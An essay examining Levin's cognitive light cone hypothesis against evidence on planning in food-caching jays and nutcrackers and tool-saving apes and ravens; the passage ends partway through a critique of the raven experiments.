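# How far ahead animals plan and whom they care about: does either track intelligence?

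## The claim that intelligence scales with the reach of goals

In theoretical biology, an agent's cognitive light cone is the region of space and time that contains the largest goals it can pursue. The agent may be an animal, a single cell, a colony or a machine. Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, proposed the concept in *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (2019) as a common scale for comparing very different minds. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022), which Levin co-wrote, describes the same region as everything an agent can care about and argues that intelligence grows as the region grows.

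Biologists can study two quantities in animals that bear on the claim. An animal's planning horizon is the length of time between its present behaviour and the outcomes that behaviour serves. Its scope of concern is the set of other individuals whose welfare it will improve at some loss to itself. If the claim is right, the species that plan furthest ahead, or that help the widest range of others, should tend to be the more intelligent ones. Whether this is so depends a good deal on what "goal", "reach" and "intelligence" mean, and Levin and his co-authors have used each of these words in more than one way.

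### Stress, care and the cone

Levin takes his notion of a goal from cybernetics, the study of feedback and control. A system has a goal in this sense if it compares its present state with a preferred state, acts to reduce the difference, and stops when the two match, as a thermostat does with temperature. The system need not be aware of anything. Many of Levin's examples are bodies rather than minds. For example, an axolotl, a kind of salamander, regrows a limb from wherever it was cut, and growth stops once the limb is complete.

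Levin calls the gap between the actual and the preferred state "stress". Doctor and colleagues use this to define care as concern for the relief of stress, and intelligence as the degree of an agent's capacity to identify and seek that relief. Care in this sense is much broader than affection. It covers whatever an agent will use energy to monitor and change, so a bacterium that swims towards sugar cares about sugar.

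The cone is a diagram in which time runs up the page, space runs across it, and the agent sits in the middle at the present moment. The past it can remember is below it, and the future it can anticipate is above. The name comes from relativity, where a light cone bounds the events that a signal can connect to a given point. As Levin (2022) states explicitly in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)*, the boundary marks the size of the agent's goals and does not directly represent how far it can see or hear. For example, a person can see a star without having any goal that involves it.

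Doctor and colleagues rank three organisms on this scale. A bacterium manages the sugar concentration around it and has a little memory and predictive power. A dog has a larger area of concern and can predict events in the short term, but they write that it probably cannot care about something that will happen 100 miles away and two months from now. Humans can have goals that outlast their lives.

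Levin's limits for the dog vary between papers. In 2019 he put them at several miles or two weeks, and in the TAME paper at the next town and two weeks. None of these passages cites an experiment on dogs. The numbers are best read as illustrations of a rough ordering. Levin conceded in 2019 that the scheme needed much more work before researchers who study animal behaviour could apply it directly.

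Levin did suggest how the cone might have grown. The simplest living things respond only to conditions here and now. Extra biochemical steps between sensor and response let a cell hold a trace of the recent past, which is how a bacterium can tell whether it is swimming towards food or away from it. Associative learning extends the cone much further. It strengthens links between stimuli, actions and rewards, with no model of the future. In the standard case, Pavlov's dog hears a neutral bell together with food often enough that it salivates at the bell, which is one step removed from the meal. People who worry about the eventual death of the sun are at the far end of Levin's scale.

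### The care cone and the physical cone

Doctor and colleagues draw two cones for each agent. The physical cone contains the states that the agent could reach from its current state under the laws of physics. The care cone contains the states that matter to it. They separate the two because an agent can care about things it cannot affect and be indifferent to things it easily could.

Their example is a game of chess. A player may want a ladder mate, in which rooks or a queen drive the enemy king to the edge of the board, after she has lost the pieces she would need for it. That position is inside her care cone but outside her physical cone. The reverse is true of a winning position that the rules allow but that she misses because she cannot read the game far enough ahead.

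The same separation applies to animals. A migrating bird can fly across an ocean, so its physical cone is enormous, but that alone doesn't show that the bird has a goal on the far shore.

The separation also produces the oddest result in the paper. In Mahāyāna Buddhism, a Bodhisattva is someone who vows to attain awakening for the benefit of all sentient beings, everywhere and for all time. According to the paper, simply making this vow gives a person an infinite care cone, while their physical cone remains that of an ordinary human. The paper grants that the person's mind will in many ways carry on as before, but it also holds that care translates into intelligence on the light-cone scheme. The vow therefore makes the person immeasurably more intelligent at once if intelligence is the width of the care cone, but hardly more intelligent if it is the ability to solve problems, although the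 paper does expect the vow to start a long process of growth.

A similar worry applies to their argument about concern for others. They claim that an agent which makes relieving others' stress one of its primary goals necessarily enlarges its cognitive boundary and becomes more intelligent. They propose a modest mechanism, in which feedback loops whose sensors normally face inwards start to take in information about somebody else. Their biological example is a sheet of cells connected by gap junctions, small channels that let molecules pass directly from one cell into the next. When one cell is injured, the chemical signal of that injury spreads to its neighbours, which cannot distinguish it from a signal of their own and respond as if they were injured. Levin is interested in how the group can then pursue a goal, such as building an organ, that no single cell could. But here concern for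 a neighbour comes from a change in how the cells are connected, and no individual cell becomes more intelligent. So broad concern could in principle require little intelligence, and an animal's concern for others would need further evidence before it counted as a sign of intelligence.

### A definition or a prediction?

One can read the claim as a definition. Levin wrote in 2019 that the size and shape of the boundary "defines the sophistication of the agent", and Doctor and colleagues hold that we can compare all intelligences directly by the scale of the goals they can represent and work towards. On this reading, a long reach is part of what "intelligent" means. A bird found to plan for next winter would move up the ranking however it did on every other test, and no observation of any animal could count against the claim. Such a definition is legitimate and can be useful for comparing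 a flatworm with a robot, but it is not a discovery about animals.

In other passages, Doctor and colleagues make a stronger claim. They call what an agent can care about "a central determinant of its degree of intelligence", and a determinant is normally different from what it determines. Later in the paper, they give a working definition of intelligence as the ability to solve problems in some defined space. Under that definition the claim could turn out to be false, since an agent might care about distant things and be bad at solving problems.

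*Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) is the most recent version of the claim and the clearest testable one. Pezzulo and Levin start from the idea, which they credit to the psychologist William James, that intelligence means reaching a fixed goal by variable means. A thirsty person can open the refrigerator, ask a waiter or drink from a river. Stranded on an island, she can light a fire to attract a passing ship. Intelligence in this sense is flexible problem-solving, including in situations the agent has not been trained for. Pezzulo and Levin then say that, "as a first approximation", a more extended cone goes with a greater ability to solve increasingly hard problems flexibly. Like Doctor and colleagues, they apply the idea to artificial intelligence as well as to living things.

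They qualify the claim in ways that make it harder to test. The cone has many dimensions, which need not increase together. A honey bee, they suggest, may navigate over a large area but have goals that don't reach far in time. A single ranking from bacterium to human therefore needs a rule for weighing distance against time, and they supply none. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026), another paper Levin co-wrote, drops the single scale and places organisms and machines in spaces with several axes, such as individual agency, computational complexity and the amount of interaction between agents.

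The other qualification is that narrowing one's scope can be an intelligent response to changed circumstances, as when a starving animal attends only to the next hour. The claim concerns the largest goals an agent *can* pursue. An animal that looks a day ahead in an experiment therefore has a horizon of at least a day, but a failure to look ahead shows little, since the animal may have had no reason to.

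The comparison can also become circular again without anyone noticing. Pezzulo and Levin's list of the cone's dimensions includes the diversity of means an agent has for reaching its goals, which is how James's formula defines intelligence. If that diversity counts towards the cone's width, wide cones will go with intelligence because both measures include the same quantity. A fair test has to measure the cone by distance in time, distance in space and the range of others an animal will help, and measure intelligence by something else.

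Levin himself has helped to devise one such measure. Chis-Ciure and Levin, in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (2025), treat intelligence as efficiency of search. They describe a problem by five items: the possible states, the moves between them, the moves that physics forbids, a way of scoring states as better or worse, and a horizon H, which is the number of steps that the agent looks ahead. They then compare the agent with a blind searcher that moves at random through the same space, under the same constraints and at the same cost per move:

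K = log₁₀ (expected cost of blind search ÷ expected cost of the agent's search)

If a random walker would need 10,000 moves to find the food and a rat needs 100, then K is 2. An agent that does no better than chance scores 0. In their models, an amoeba following a chemical trail is about two hundred times as efficient as blind search, which gives a K of a little over 2. The highest figure, about a sextillion times, or a K of 21, is for a flatworm that regrows its head in a solution of barium, a poison it would never meet in nature. It does this by changing the activity of a small number of its genes, and its score is so high because a blind search through all the possible combinations of genes would take an impractically long time. K is therefore meaningful only relative to a particular problem, and ranking species by it would require giving them all the same problem.

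K and H are separate quantities. An animal that follows a scent one step at a time might reach the food as efficiently as an animal that plans the whole route, and the two would then have the same K but very different horizons. Whether efficient searchers also tend to have long horizons is therefore an empirical question.

There is a decent argument that intelligence should scale with the reach of an agent's goals. In the TAME paper, Levin makes intelligence roughly proportional to an agent's ability to use memory and prediction to avoid getting stuck at a local maximum, a position that looks better than any the agent can reach in one step, though a better one exists further away. A dog straining at a fence with meat on the other side is stuck in this way if the gate is behind it. To reach the meat, the dog must first move away from it, which an agent that looks only one step ahead will never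 do. Chis-Ciure and Levin's formalism includes the same idea, since an unforeseen obstacle affects the agent's choices only once it falls within the planning horizon, H.

This argument supports looking as far ahead as the problem extends. It gives no reason to think that an animal that prepares for a season three months away will be any better at a problem that takes thirty seconds. It is also only about time, so it gives no reason to link concern for others with intelligence.

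### Three kinds of reach

Suppose a squirrel buries a nut in October and eats it in January. There are three answers to how far ahead it reached, depending on what one wants to know.

Functional reach is how far ahead or away the benefit of a behaviour lies, whatever mechanism produces it. If a squirrel buries a nut and eats it three months later, in January, the functional reach of burying it is three months, even if the squirrel was following a simple routine in which short days and a nut in the paws set off digging. Natural selection would explain the three-month reach, because squirrels that dug would have left more descendants than squirrels that did not, and the squirrel itself would need no information about January.

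Corrective reach is how far off an outcome can be while the animal still adjusts its behaviour to secure it after a disturbance. Measuring it requires an experimenter to interfere. If the experimenter uncovers a buried nut and the squirrel covers it again, the squirrel may have corrected only the nut's exposure, an outcome a few seconds away. A better experiment would leave the burying alone and spoil the later meal. If nuts in one patch of ground always rotted by January, a squirrel that moved its stores to drier ground the following autumn would have corrected for an outcome three months off.

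Represented reach is how far away in time or space an outcome can be with the animal still acting on an internal model of it. The squirrel that gave up on the wet patch might have no such model. It might have learned to avoid the patch after a bad result there, though linking an action to a result three months later would be remarkable for associative learning. If a squirrel with a model of winter found out in October that there would be plenty of food in January, it could bury fewer nuts that year, before it had learned to do so from experience of any winter. It could also be wrong about January, and the philosopher Fred Adams, one of the critics whom Chis-Ciure and Levin answer, makes this possibility of error a condition for having a representation.

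Mental time travel is more demanding still, because it means re-experiencing particular past events and imagining particular future ones. A squirrel capable of it would remember one hungry morning last January and picture another to come. To act on a model of winter, the squirrel would need only a general expectation that food will be scarce.

Of the three kinds, only corrective reach matches Levin's notion of a goal. In the TAME paper, he identifies goal-directedness by plasticity, the ability to reach the same end from different starting points, and persistence, the tendency to reach it despite disturbances. Chis-Ciure and Levin define the cone as the scale of the goal state that a system can reliably achieve despite impediments, which amounts to corrective reach.

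Some of the definitions also require representation. Doctor and colleagues write of goals that agents can "represent and work" towards, and *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* defines the cone by the goals that an agent can represent and pursue. But the standard for representation is low. Chis-Ciure and Levin count a stable pattern of voltages in a flatworm's body as a representation because it fixes how many heads the worm will grow if cut. Pezzulo and Levin allow that a model may be implicit in an organism's body or habits. By that standard any stored set point qualifies, and the practical test is still whether the system corrects for disturbances.

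Functional reach alone is therefore not evidence for the claim. This is easy to overlook, and I think Levin does so in one of his own examples.

Functional reach by itself is therefore no evidence for the claim. Levin argued in 2019 that normal body cells work towards goals on a scale of decades, since they maintain a body that may last a hundred years, while cancer cells work on a scale of a year or so, because their growth may kill the body by then. But a cell that repairs damage as it occurs is correcting the present state of the tissue. Similarly, a thermostat that holds a room at 20 degrees for fifty years has a corrective reach of a few minutes.

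How an animal achieves its corrective reach also matters in judging its intelligence. In a symposium that Chis-Ciure and Levin discuss, the psychologist Nicola Clayton distinguishes flexible problem-solving, which an animal can transfer to new contexts, from rules of thumb and associative learning. On this view, a long reach that depends on association would be little evidence of intelligence. Lars Chittka, who studies bees, replies in effect that the distinction is less sharp, because the circuits that handle simple associative learning can also support rule learning and some logical operations. If he is right, explaining an animal's behavior by association lowers the estimate of its intelligence but doesn't settle how intelligent it is.

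### Measuring intelligence apart from reach

The usual candidate for an independent measure is general intelligence, or g, which is whatever makes individuals or species that do well on one cognitive task tend to do well on others. People who score well on vocabulary tend to score well on arithmetic and on puzzles with shapes, and psychologists can summarize the overlap in a single number. Researchers still dispute how far anything similar holds for other animals.

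Researchers who compare species therefore use proxies for intelligence. The most direct is a test battery, the same set of tasks given to many individuals or species. Where no battery exists, they often use brain size, either absolute or relative to body size, or the number of neurons in all or part of the brain. These measure the brain's physical makeup rather than what the animal can do with it. Large animals tend to have large brains however they use them, and a neuron count leaves out how the neurons connect.

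Test batteries have a different weakness, a small-scale version of the circularity problem. If one of the tasks requires the animal to wait for a reward or prepare for a later event, the score already partly measures planning horizon, so some correlation between the two is guaranteed. The tasks that bear on Levin's claim are those an animal could in principle solve without looking far ahead or helping anyone. The claim would be weakened if animals that did badly on such tasks still corrected for outcomes months away, or if some of the best problem-solvers had short horizons and helped only themselves.

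## Jays, nutcrackers and other birds that store food

Clark's nutcracker is a member of the crow family that lives in the mountains of western North America. In late summer and autumn it buries thousands of pine seeds, a few at a time, and eats them over the following months. Biologists call this caching. Wild nutcrackers return to their caches as much as 7 to 11 months after making them, according to the review *Behavioural and neural bases of orientation in food-storing birds*. If a nutcracker buries a seed in October and eats it in July, the burying has a functional reach of nine months, about twenty times the two weeks that Levin allowed a dog.

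Nutcrackers find their stored seeds mostly by remembering where they put them. Corvids, the crow family, recover 50 to 99% of their own caches and rely on sight rather than smell, according to *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* (Brea, Clayton and Gerstner, 2023). The ornithologist Russell Balda controlled where birds could hide seeds by building a floor with 330 holes, which he could fill with cups of sand or close with plugs, and the birds still found their caches. Susan Milius reports in *Science News* that Balda also had a graduate student hide seeds, and after 30 days the student found only about half as many as a bird typically did. Captive nutcrackers have remembered their cache sites for at least nine months.

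A nutcracker storing food in October may not be thinking about July, even if it later remembers exactly where the food is. The same is true of a squirrel burying a nut. Most experiments on what food-storing birds mentally represent have used jays, which readily store food in ice-cube trays filled with sand or wood chips.

### What jays remember about their caches

Scrub-jays, from western North America, store insects as well as nuts, and insects rot. Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson used this in a 1998 experiment, which Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke (2025) describe in *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays*. A jay hid either wax worms or peanuts, and 120 hours later it hid the other food in a different place. Four hours after that, it could search both places. Jays prefer worms to peanuts, but these had learned in training that worms are still good after 4 hours and rotten after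 124. For the tests, the experimenters removed all the food so that smell could not guide the search. The jays looked for worms when the worms would have been 4 hours old and for peanuts when the worms would have been 124 hours old. Jays that had never come across a rotten worm did not switch to peanuts.

Clayton and Dickinson called this ability episodic-like memory. Episodic memory is the conscious recollection of events in one's own past, and they added "-like" because a behavioural test cannot show what a bird experiences when it remembers. Davies and Clayton (2024), in *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, give three criteria. The animal must recall what happened, where and when; it must hold all three in a single representation; and it must be able to use the memory in ways that were not fixed when the memory was formed.

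A later experiment with scrub-jays tested the last criterion. On each of three successive days, the birds hid peanuts in one half of a new tray and crickets in the other. They had previously learned that crickets keep for three days. On days four and five they got the first two trays back and found the crickets rotten. On day six they searched the third tray less for crickets than for peanuts. They had hidden those crickets before they had any reason to expect spoilage, so they were applying new information to an old memory.

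The results are less solid than their fame suggests. Worsfold and her co-authors ran a version with delays of 4 and 76 hours and two extra trays in which the birds had hidden nothing. Eleven scrub-jays began the study, but only four completed both tests. All four went first to the worms after the short delay. After the long one, one bird went first to the pine nuts, as expected by chance with four trays. The total number of searches for each food did not change significantly between the delays. When direct pokes of the beak were counted separately from broad sweeps, they fit the expected pattern significantly only in the birds' preference for the worm tray after the short delay. One clear result among many comparisons on four birds is weak support for the original finding, though Worsfold and her colleagues interpret their data as further support for it.

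A jay might pass such a test by keeping an updated list of which foods are where and whether they are still fresh, without remembering hiding them. Zentall (2025), in *Episodic memory in animals?*, points out that people can likewise know what was signed in Philadelphia on 4 July 1776 without remembering the signing. He prefers to test animals, without warning, on a detail they had no reason to learn. Eurasian jays, a related species, have passed one such test by recalling a visual marker, according to *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) show episodic-like memory through the incidental encoding of information*.

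Remembering the past and imagining the future seem to be closely connected, at least in humans. The musician Clive Wearing, whose hippocampus was destroyed by an infection, can do neither, and brain scans of healthy people show that the same areas are active during both. Psychologists therefore expected that a bird with something like episodic memory might also have something like foresight.

Jays anticipate the immediate results of a search. In 1999 Clayton and Dickinson had scrub-jays hide three peanuts and three pieces of dog kibble in each of two trays. The birds then recovered the peanuts from the first tray and the kibble from the second, leaving only kibble in the first and only peanuts in the second. Next the experimenters let them eat kibble until they no longer wanted it. The jays then searched the second tray, where peanuts should still have been. If they had merely associated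 trays with foods, they should have preferred the first tray, where they had handled peanuts six times (three hiding and three recovering them), compared with three times at the second. This is good evidence of represented reach, but the outcome the birds were acting on was only seconds away.

### Acting for a need not yet felt

According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, only humans can act to meet a need they do not currently feel. A hungry animal that stores food does not disprove this, because its present hunger may be driving it. To test the hypothesis, an experimenter has to make what the animal wants now differ from what it will want later.

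Experimenters can use feeding to separate what a jay wants now from what it will want later. A jay that has eaten its fill of one food wants less of that food for a while but still wants others, and it caches less of the food it is tired of. Correia, Dickinson and Clayton (2007) fed scrub-jays their fill of one food before the birds cached. Before the birds recovered their caches, the team fed some of them the same food again and others a different one. The birds in the second group would by then want the food they had been tired of when they cached. Cheke and Clayton (2012) ran a similar experiment with Eurasian jays, but each bird had to provide for two different future needs. According to Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021) in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future*, both teams reported that the jays favoured the food they would want later, even when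 they had little desire for it at the time.

Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis, who have argued that only humans travel mentally in time, objected to that description. According to *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, they argued that the scrub-jays had not preferred to store the food that would become more desirable. Another difficulty is that the jays in these experiments cached and recovered food several times, so they had a chance to learn from the results.

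The best evidence that jays plan is still an experiment that Raby, Alexis and colleagues published in 2007. For six days, each scrub-jay spent alternate mornings in one of two compartments at the ends of its cage. In one compartment it always got breakfast, and in the other it had no food for the first two hours. All the food was powdered, so the birds could not cache any. On the sixth evening, without warning, the jays got whole nuts for the first time and could hide them in either compartment. They had not gone hungry that evening. *Time in mind*, a review of research on how humans and animals perceive time, reports that the eight birds hid an average of about 16.3 items in the compartment without breakfast and 5.4 in the other (p = 0.02).

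In a second experiment, the jays got breakfast in both compartments, peanuts in one and kibble in the other. When given both foods in the evening, they tended to put peanuts in the kibble compartment and kibble in the peanut compartment. If this is planning, the jays were thinking one night ahead.

### Two explanations that do not involve planning

Critics have proposed two other processes that could produce these results. One is learning at the moment of recovery. A jay that finds the food it now wants in its caches would remember hiding it there, and the good outcome would strengthen the tendency to do the same again. By the second or third session it would be caching the right food without having considered the future. This would explain the experiments of Correia's team and of Cheke and Clayton, as well as an earlier finding that scrub-jays stop caching a food that has always spoiled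 by the time they recover it. It cannot explain Raby's results, because those birds cached only once and had no previous recovery to learn from.

The psychologist Sara Shettleworth suggested the other process, a tendency to spread food evenly. On this view, a jay prefers to hide a food where it has previously found little of it. Jays would then store food in the empty compartment in Raby's first experiment, and kibble in the peanut compartment in her second. The habit would be useful in the wild because a thief that prefers one kind of food couldn't take the whole supply from a single area. A little evidence from the field supports the idea, as American crows carry the walnuts they collect up to 2 kilometres and don't cache them near the trees.

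Learning at recovery and spreading food evenly each explain only some of the experiments, but together they explain all of them. Planning would explain them all with one ability, but that isn't a large advantage, since a jay could easily have both of the simpler habits. Learning at recovery would give the jay corrective reach, while spreading food evenly would give it only functional reach.

Amodio and colleagues designed a test in which planning and even spreading would lead to opposite choices. On nine successive mornings, Eurasian jays had 15 minutes in one of three compartments. The compartment changed on a three-day cycle and the food, powdered peanuts or powdered macadamia nuts, on a two-day cycle. For a bird that started in compartment A with peanuts, it went like this:

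| Compartment | Food on its three visits | Food due on the next visit | Food a planner should hide | Food an even spreader should hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | peanuts, macadamias, peanuts | macadamias | peanuts | macadamias |
| B | macadamias, peanuts, macadamias | peanuts | macadamias | peanuts |
| C | peanuts, macadamias, peanuts | macadamias | peanuts | macadamias |

About three hours after the ninth visit, each jay got whole nuts of both kinds and could cache them in any of the three compartments. A jay might plan only for the next morning, in which case it should put peanuts in A and ignore B and C.

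Six jays completed the test, and neither hypothesis fitted the results. The researchers compared 13 statistical models of the birds' choices. A model in which each bird had its own preferences among the nuts and ignored the compartments had a probability of 0.997, compared with 0.0014 for the best planning model and 0.00001 for the best even-spreading model. But the data were limited, because one of the six birds hid nothing and another hid only one item.

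The team thought the task might have been too hard, so they ran a simpler version in which the bowl in the morning was either full or empty. Six jays completed this version too, five of them the same birds as before. The best model was again one in which the jays ignored the compartment, with a probability of 0.72, compared with 0.16 for even spreading and 0.002 for planning. One jay, for example, hid 7, 8 and 7 items in the three compartments.

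This does not refute Raby's result. Her jays belonged to another species, spent two hours rather than 15 minutes in a compartment, and always found the same conditions in the same place. A wild jay probably never meets a food supply that follows a two-day cycle in one respect and a three-day cycle in another. Each bird was also tested only once, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of either kind. But an animal that represented the next few mornings should have been able to cope with a regular cycle, and these birds showed no sign of doing so.

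*Dimensions of corvid consciousness* (Veit, Browning and colleagues, 2025) reports that a closer repetition by Martin and colleagues (2021), who gave the breakfast test to Canada jays, also failed to reproduce Raby's result. Canada jays spend the winter in northern forests and live largely on stored food, so their caching has a functional reach longer than a single night. If a long functional reach went with foresight, these jays should have been good candidates to pass. But the test included only six birds, and Brea and colleagues argue that this may have been too few.

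### A simulated jay with no model of the future

Brea and colleagues built a three-part computer model of a jay that cannot imagine the future, then ran it through 28 published caching experiments to see where it would fail.

The first is a set of hunger levels, one for each food. Eating a food lowers the hunger for it, and hunger for a food makes the bird more likely to eat or cache it.

The second is a memory. When the bird hides a cricket in a tray, a connection forms between the neurons that respond to that tray and a neuron that stands for crickets. There is a series of layers, each with its own cricket neuron, and every night the connection moves to the next layer. When the bird sees the tray again, the layer that becomes active shows how old the cache is. This memory can handle the experiment with the three trays of crickets. On day four, the first tray activates the cricket neuron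 in the fourth layer. The cricket is rotten, so the link from that neuron to searching weakens. On day six, the third tray, now as old as the first was on day four, activates the same neuron, and the bird has little inclination to look for crickets there. It has generalised from one tray to another without reasoning about decay.

The third part is a set of weights that determine how strongly the bird prefers to cache each food in each place. Two rules change them. If the bird is hungry for a food while a caching site is available, the weight for that food at that site slowly rises. This accounts for Raby's breakfast test, because after several hungry mornings in one compartment, the simulated jay is more inclined to cache there, even though it has no expectation about the next day. The other rule applies when the bird returns for its food. Seeing the tray brings back the memory of the hidden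 food and reactivates the connections involved in hiding it. These connections get stronger if the food is there and fresh, and weaker if it has gone or spoiled.

In an experiment by de Kort and colleagues (2007), scrub-jays hid worms in tray A while a plastic cover blocked tray B. Before the birds returned a day later, the experimenters moved the worms from A to B. After two such trials, these jays preferred to cache in B, while jays whose worms had not been moved preferred A. The simulated birds did the same, because finding no worms in A had lowered their weight for caching there.

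The researchers generated 100,000 simulated groups for each experiment. With as many birds as in the original studies, the model reproduced the significance level of the main statistical tests in about half of the experiments, on average. With ten times as many birds, it did so in 85 to 90%. This is the basis for their remark about the Canada jays, since a real effect will often fail to show up in six birds. A single success with eight birds is also less convincing, because significant results from very small samples are more often flukes.

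They also built a rival model that does plan. Before caching, the simulated bird searches a record of its past for moments like the present one, replays what came next and is more inclined to cache if the replay ends well. This model fitted the 28 experiments no better than the one without planning. Switching off changes in the caching weights made the fit worse for the planning experiments but not for the others, which suggests that the results of the planning experiments depend on some mechanism that adjusts where and what a bird caches.

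The learning model has many adjustable quantities, which Brea and colleagues tuned separately for each experiment. When they used a single setting for all 28 experiments, the model could not capture how much the results varied between studies. The planning model is only one way of formalising mental time travel, and another might fit better. The work therefore establishes that no existing caching experiment requires mental time travel, but it leaves open whether jays are capable of it. Brea and colleagues propose an experiment that could distinguish their two models. Similar learning models exist for the apes, ravens and crows that save tools.

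The simulated jay matters to the claim about cognitive light cones because it can correct its caching however long ago it hid the food, provided it still remembers doing so. Associative learning has trouble with long delays, but the simulated jay avoids this because the sight of the cache brings back the memory of making it just as the bird finds out what has become of the food. A real nutcracker that worked this way could in principle correct its caching for outcomes nine months away without representing the future at all. The caching experiments described above don't test this, since the adjustments they report were to outcomes a few hours or about a day away.

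### Does storing food go with general ability?

Some food-storing behaviour needs very little intelligence. The ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt raised red squirrels on soft food in bare cages, with no nuts to handle and no earth to dig in. When he gave them nuts as adults, they ate some and then tried to bury others. They scratched at the hard floor, pressed the nut down with the snout and made covering movements, although there was no earth to move. They had never been through a winter or seen another squirrel bury anything. Jays also cache stones, which they cannot eat.

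Remembering thousands of caches seems to depend on a specialised memory for places rather than on general intelligence. *Performance of 4 seed-caching corvid species in operant tests* (Olson, Kamil and colleagues, 1995) compared Clark's nutcrackers, which depend most on stored food, with pinyon jays, scrub-jays and Mexican jays, which depend on it to varying degrees. Each bird saw a sample, waited, and then had to choose whichever of two options differed from the sample, in colour in one version of the test and in position in the other. Nutcrackers were the best at positions, but on colours the order of the species did not follow their dependence on stored food. General intelligence should have helped with both versions, so it would not explain why the results differed between them.

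Even in memory for places, how the species rank depends on the test. In one maze experiment, nutcrackers and pinyon jays learned faster and more accurately than scrub-jays and Mexican jays, as their ways of life would suggest. But Gould-Beierle (2000), in *A comparison of four corvid species in a working and reference memory task*, found that pinyon jays and scrub-jays did better than nutcrackers in another maze. The nutcrackers did no better than jackdaws, which do not store food.

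Pictures gave a similar result to colours. *Examination of long-term visual memorization capacity in the Clark's nutcracker* (2018) describes an experiment in which nutcrackers had to memorise whether to respond to the left or to the right for each picture in a growing set. They memorised a little over 500 pictures. Pigeons, which do not store food and are not particularly known for intelligence, have memorised about 800 on the same kind of task. Only two nutcrackers took part, so the exact figure means little, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a bird that remembers thousands of caches must have an exceptional memory for everything.

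Corvids do well on many tests of problem-solving, and Veit and colleagues compare them with the great apes. Corvids outperform other birds less consistently on reversal learning, in which an animal learns which of two options brings food and then has to switch when the other one does. They did better than chickens, quails and a species of parrot in some studies, but chickens and Galápagos woodpecker finches did as well as crows in others.

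Another way to look for a connection would be to compare individuals within a species. Eurasian jays that do well on one task involving physical problems tend to do well on others, and *Waiting for a better possibility* treats this pattern across five tasks as evidence of a general intelligence factor. That study compared the jays' scores with how long they would wait for better food, not with how well they cached for a later need. The caching experiments, with six or eight birds each, are too small to show whether jays with higher scores also cache better for later needs.

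## Apes, ravens and crows that save tools for later

The psychologist Endel Tulving took his test of foresight from an Estonian folktale. A girl dreams that she is at a party where everyone is eating chocolate pudding, but she can't have any because she has no spoon. The next night she takes a spoon to bed. In the spoon test, an animal first meets a problem that it can solve only with a particular tool. Later, usually in a different place, it is offered the tool when it cannot use it. The animal passes if it takes the tool and still has it when the problem returns.

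Saving a tool for later is a stricter test of planning than storing food. Natural selection has had a long time to shape how jays hide nuts, but it has done much less to prepare an orangutan to keep a piece of plastic until morning. A habit of spreading food evenly might explain some of the jay results, but it wouldn't lead an animal to pick up a tool. Learning from past rewards can, and most of the dispute over tool-saving is about whether such learning is enough to explain it.

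### Apes that keep a tool overnight

Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call gave bonobos and orangutans a version of the spoon test in *Apes save tools for future use* (2006). According to Scientific American, they taught five bonobos and five orangutans to use a tool to get fruit out of an apparatus. They then blocked the apparatus and let each ape choose from suitable and unsuitable tools. After a few minutes they sent the ape to a waiting room, cleared away whatever it had left behind, and let it back in an hour later. The ape could get the fruit only if it had taken a suitable tool to the waiting room and brought it back.

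The apes managed this about 30% of the time, according to Live Science's *In the Tool Shed, Apes Plan Ahead*. That rate is modest, but an ape could easily have left the room with nothing, and Mulcahy and Call found that the apes took and kept the right tools more often than a baseline rate. The apes did about as well when they had to keep the tool overnight, for 14 hours. They also succeeded when they could not see the apparatus while choosing a tool.

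Mulcahy and Call added a control for simple learning. Four new apes got food if they came back with the right tool, without having to use it. If apes just repeat whatever has led to food, these four should have learned to bring the tool too. Science News' *Mental Leap* reports that two never did and the other two seldom did.

Mathias and Helena Osvath (2008) tested two female chimpanzees and a male orangutan at Furuvik Zoo in Sweden. According to Live Science's *Like Humans, Other Apes Plan Ahead*, the apes learned to use a hose as a straw for drinking fruit soup. Given a choice between a favourite fruit to eat at once and the hose to use 70 minutes later, they chose the hose more often. When offered objects they had never seen, the apes tended to take the one that would work like a hose. They could not have come to like that particular object through past meals, although they may have liked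 it because it resembled the hose. The results also come from only three animals at one zoo.

In the experiments of *Chimpanzees fail to plan in an exchange task* (2008), three chimpanzees planned for a tool task, but every chimpanzee failed when it had to keep an object and later exchange it with a person for food. The researchers concluded that chimpanzees can plan only when the outcome depends on their behaviour alone.

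### Ravens that save stones and bottle caps

Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, ran similar tests with five hand-raised ravens, four of them in each task. In one task, a raven had to put a stone into a box to release food. In the other, it had to give a person a bottle cap in exchange for food. Wild ravens do not habitually use tools, and no one has seen them barter. But they do hide food, and the ravens in the experiment also hid the stones and caps, so saving an object was not entirely new to them.

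Before the tests, the ravens learned to use the stone and the cap, and they handled other objects that never produced food. An hour after seeing the box, or the person asking for a cap, each raven could choose from a tray of four objects elsewhere. The box or the person returned 15 minutes later. The ravens used the stone successfully in 79% of trials. One bird lowered this figure by inventing a way to open the box without the stone. In the bartering task, the ravens picked the cap on 143 of 144 occasions and later exchanged 78% of the caps.

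The delay in the second experiment was 17 hours, again including a night. The ravens used the stone in 16 of 18 trials and exchanged the cap in 23 of 24, whereas choosing at random from the tray would have succeeded one time in four. In the third experiment, the tray also held a small piece of food that the birds could eat immediately. They chose the stone or the cap over the food in about 74% of trials when the delay was 15 minutes, and in every trial when there was no delay.

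Kabadayi and Osvath make two arguments that the ravens were planning. First, the birds chose correctly before they had any experience of the delay. The five birds had eight first trials across the two tasks, and they chose the right object in all eight and used it in six. Second, the birds chose the tool, a stone, more often when the reward was closer in time. Kabadayi and Osvath argue that if the birds had simply liked the stone, they would have taken it equally often whatever the delay.

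### A simulated raven that learns to like stones

Redshaw, Taylor and Suddendorf (2017) objected that the stone had become valuable to the ravens by the time of the test, because it had repeatedly led to food and the other objects on the tray never had. A dog gets excited at the sight of its lead because walks have followed it in the past, whether or not the dog expects a walk later. Ravens might pick up the stone for the same reason and then use it when they next came across the box.

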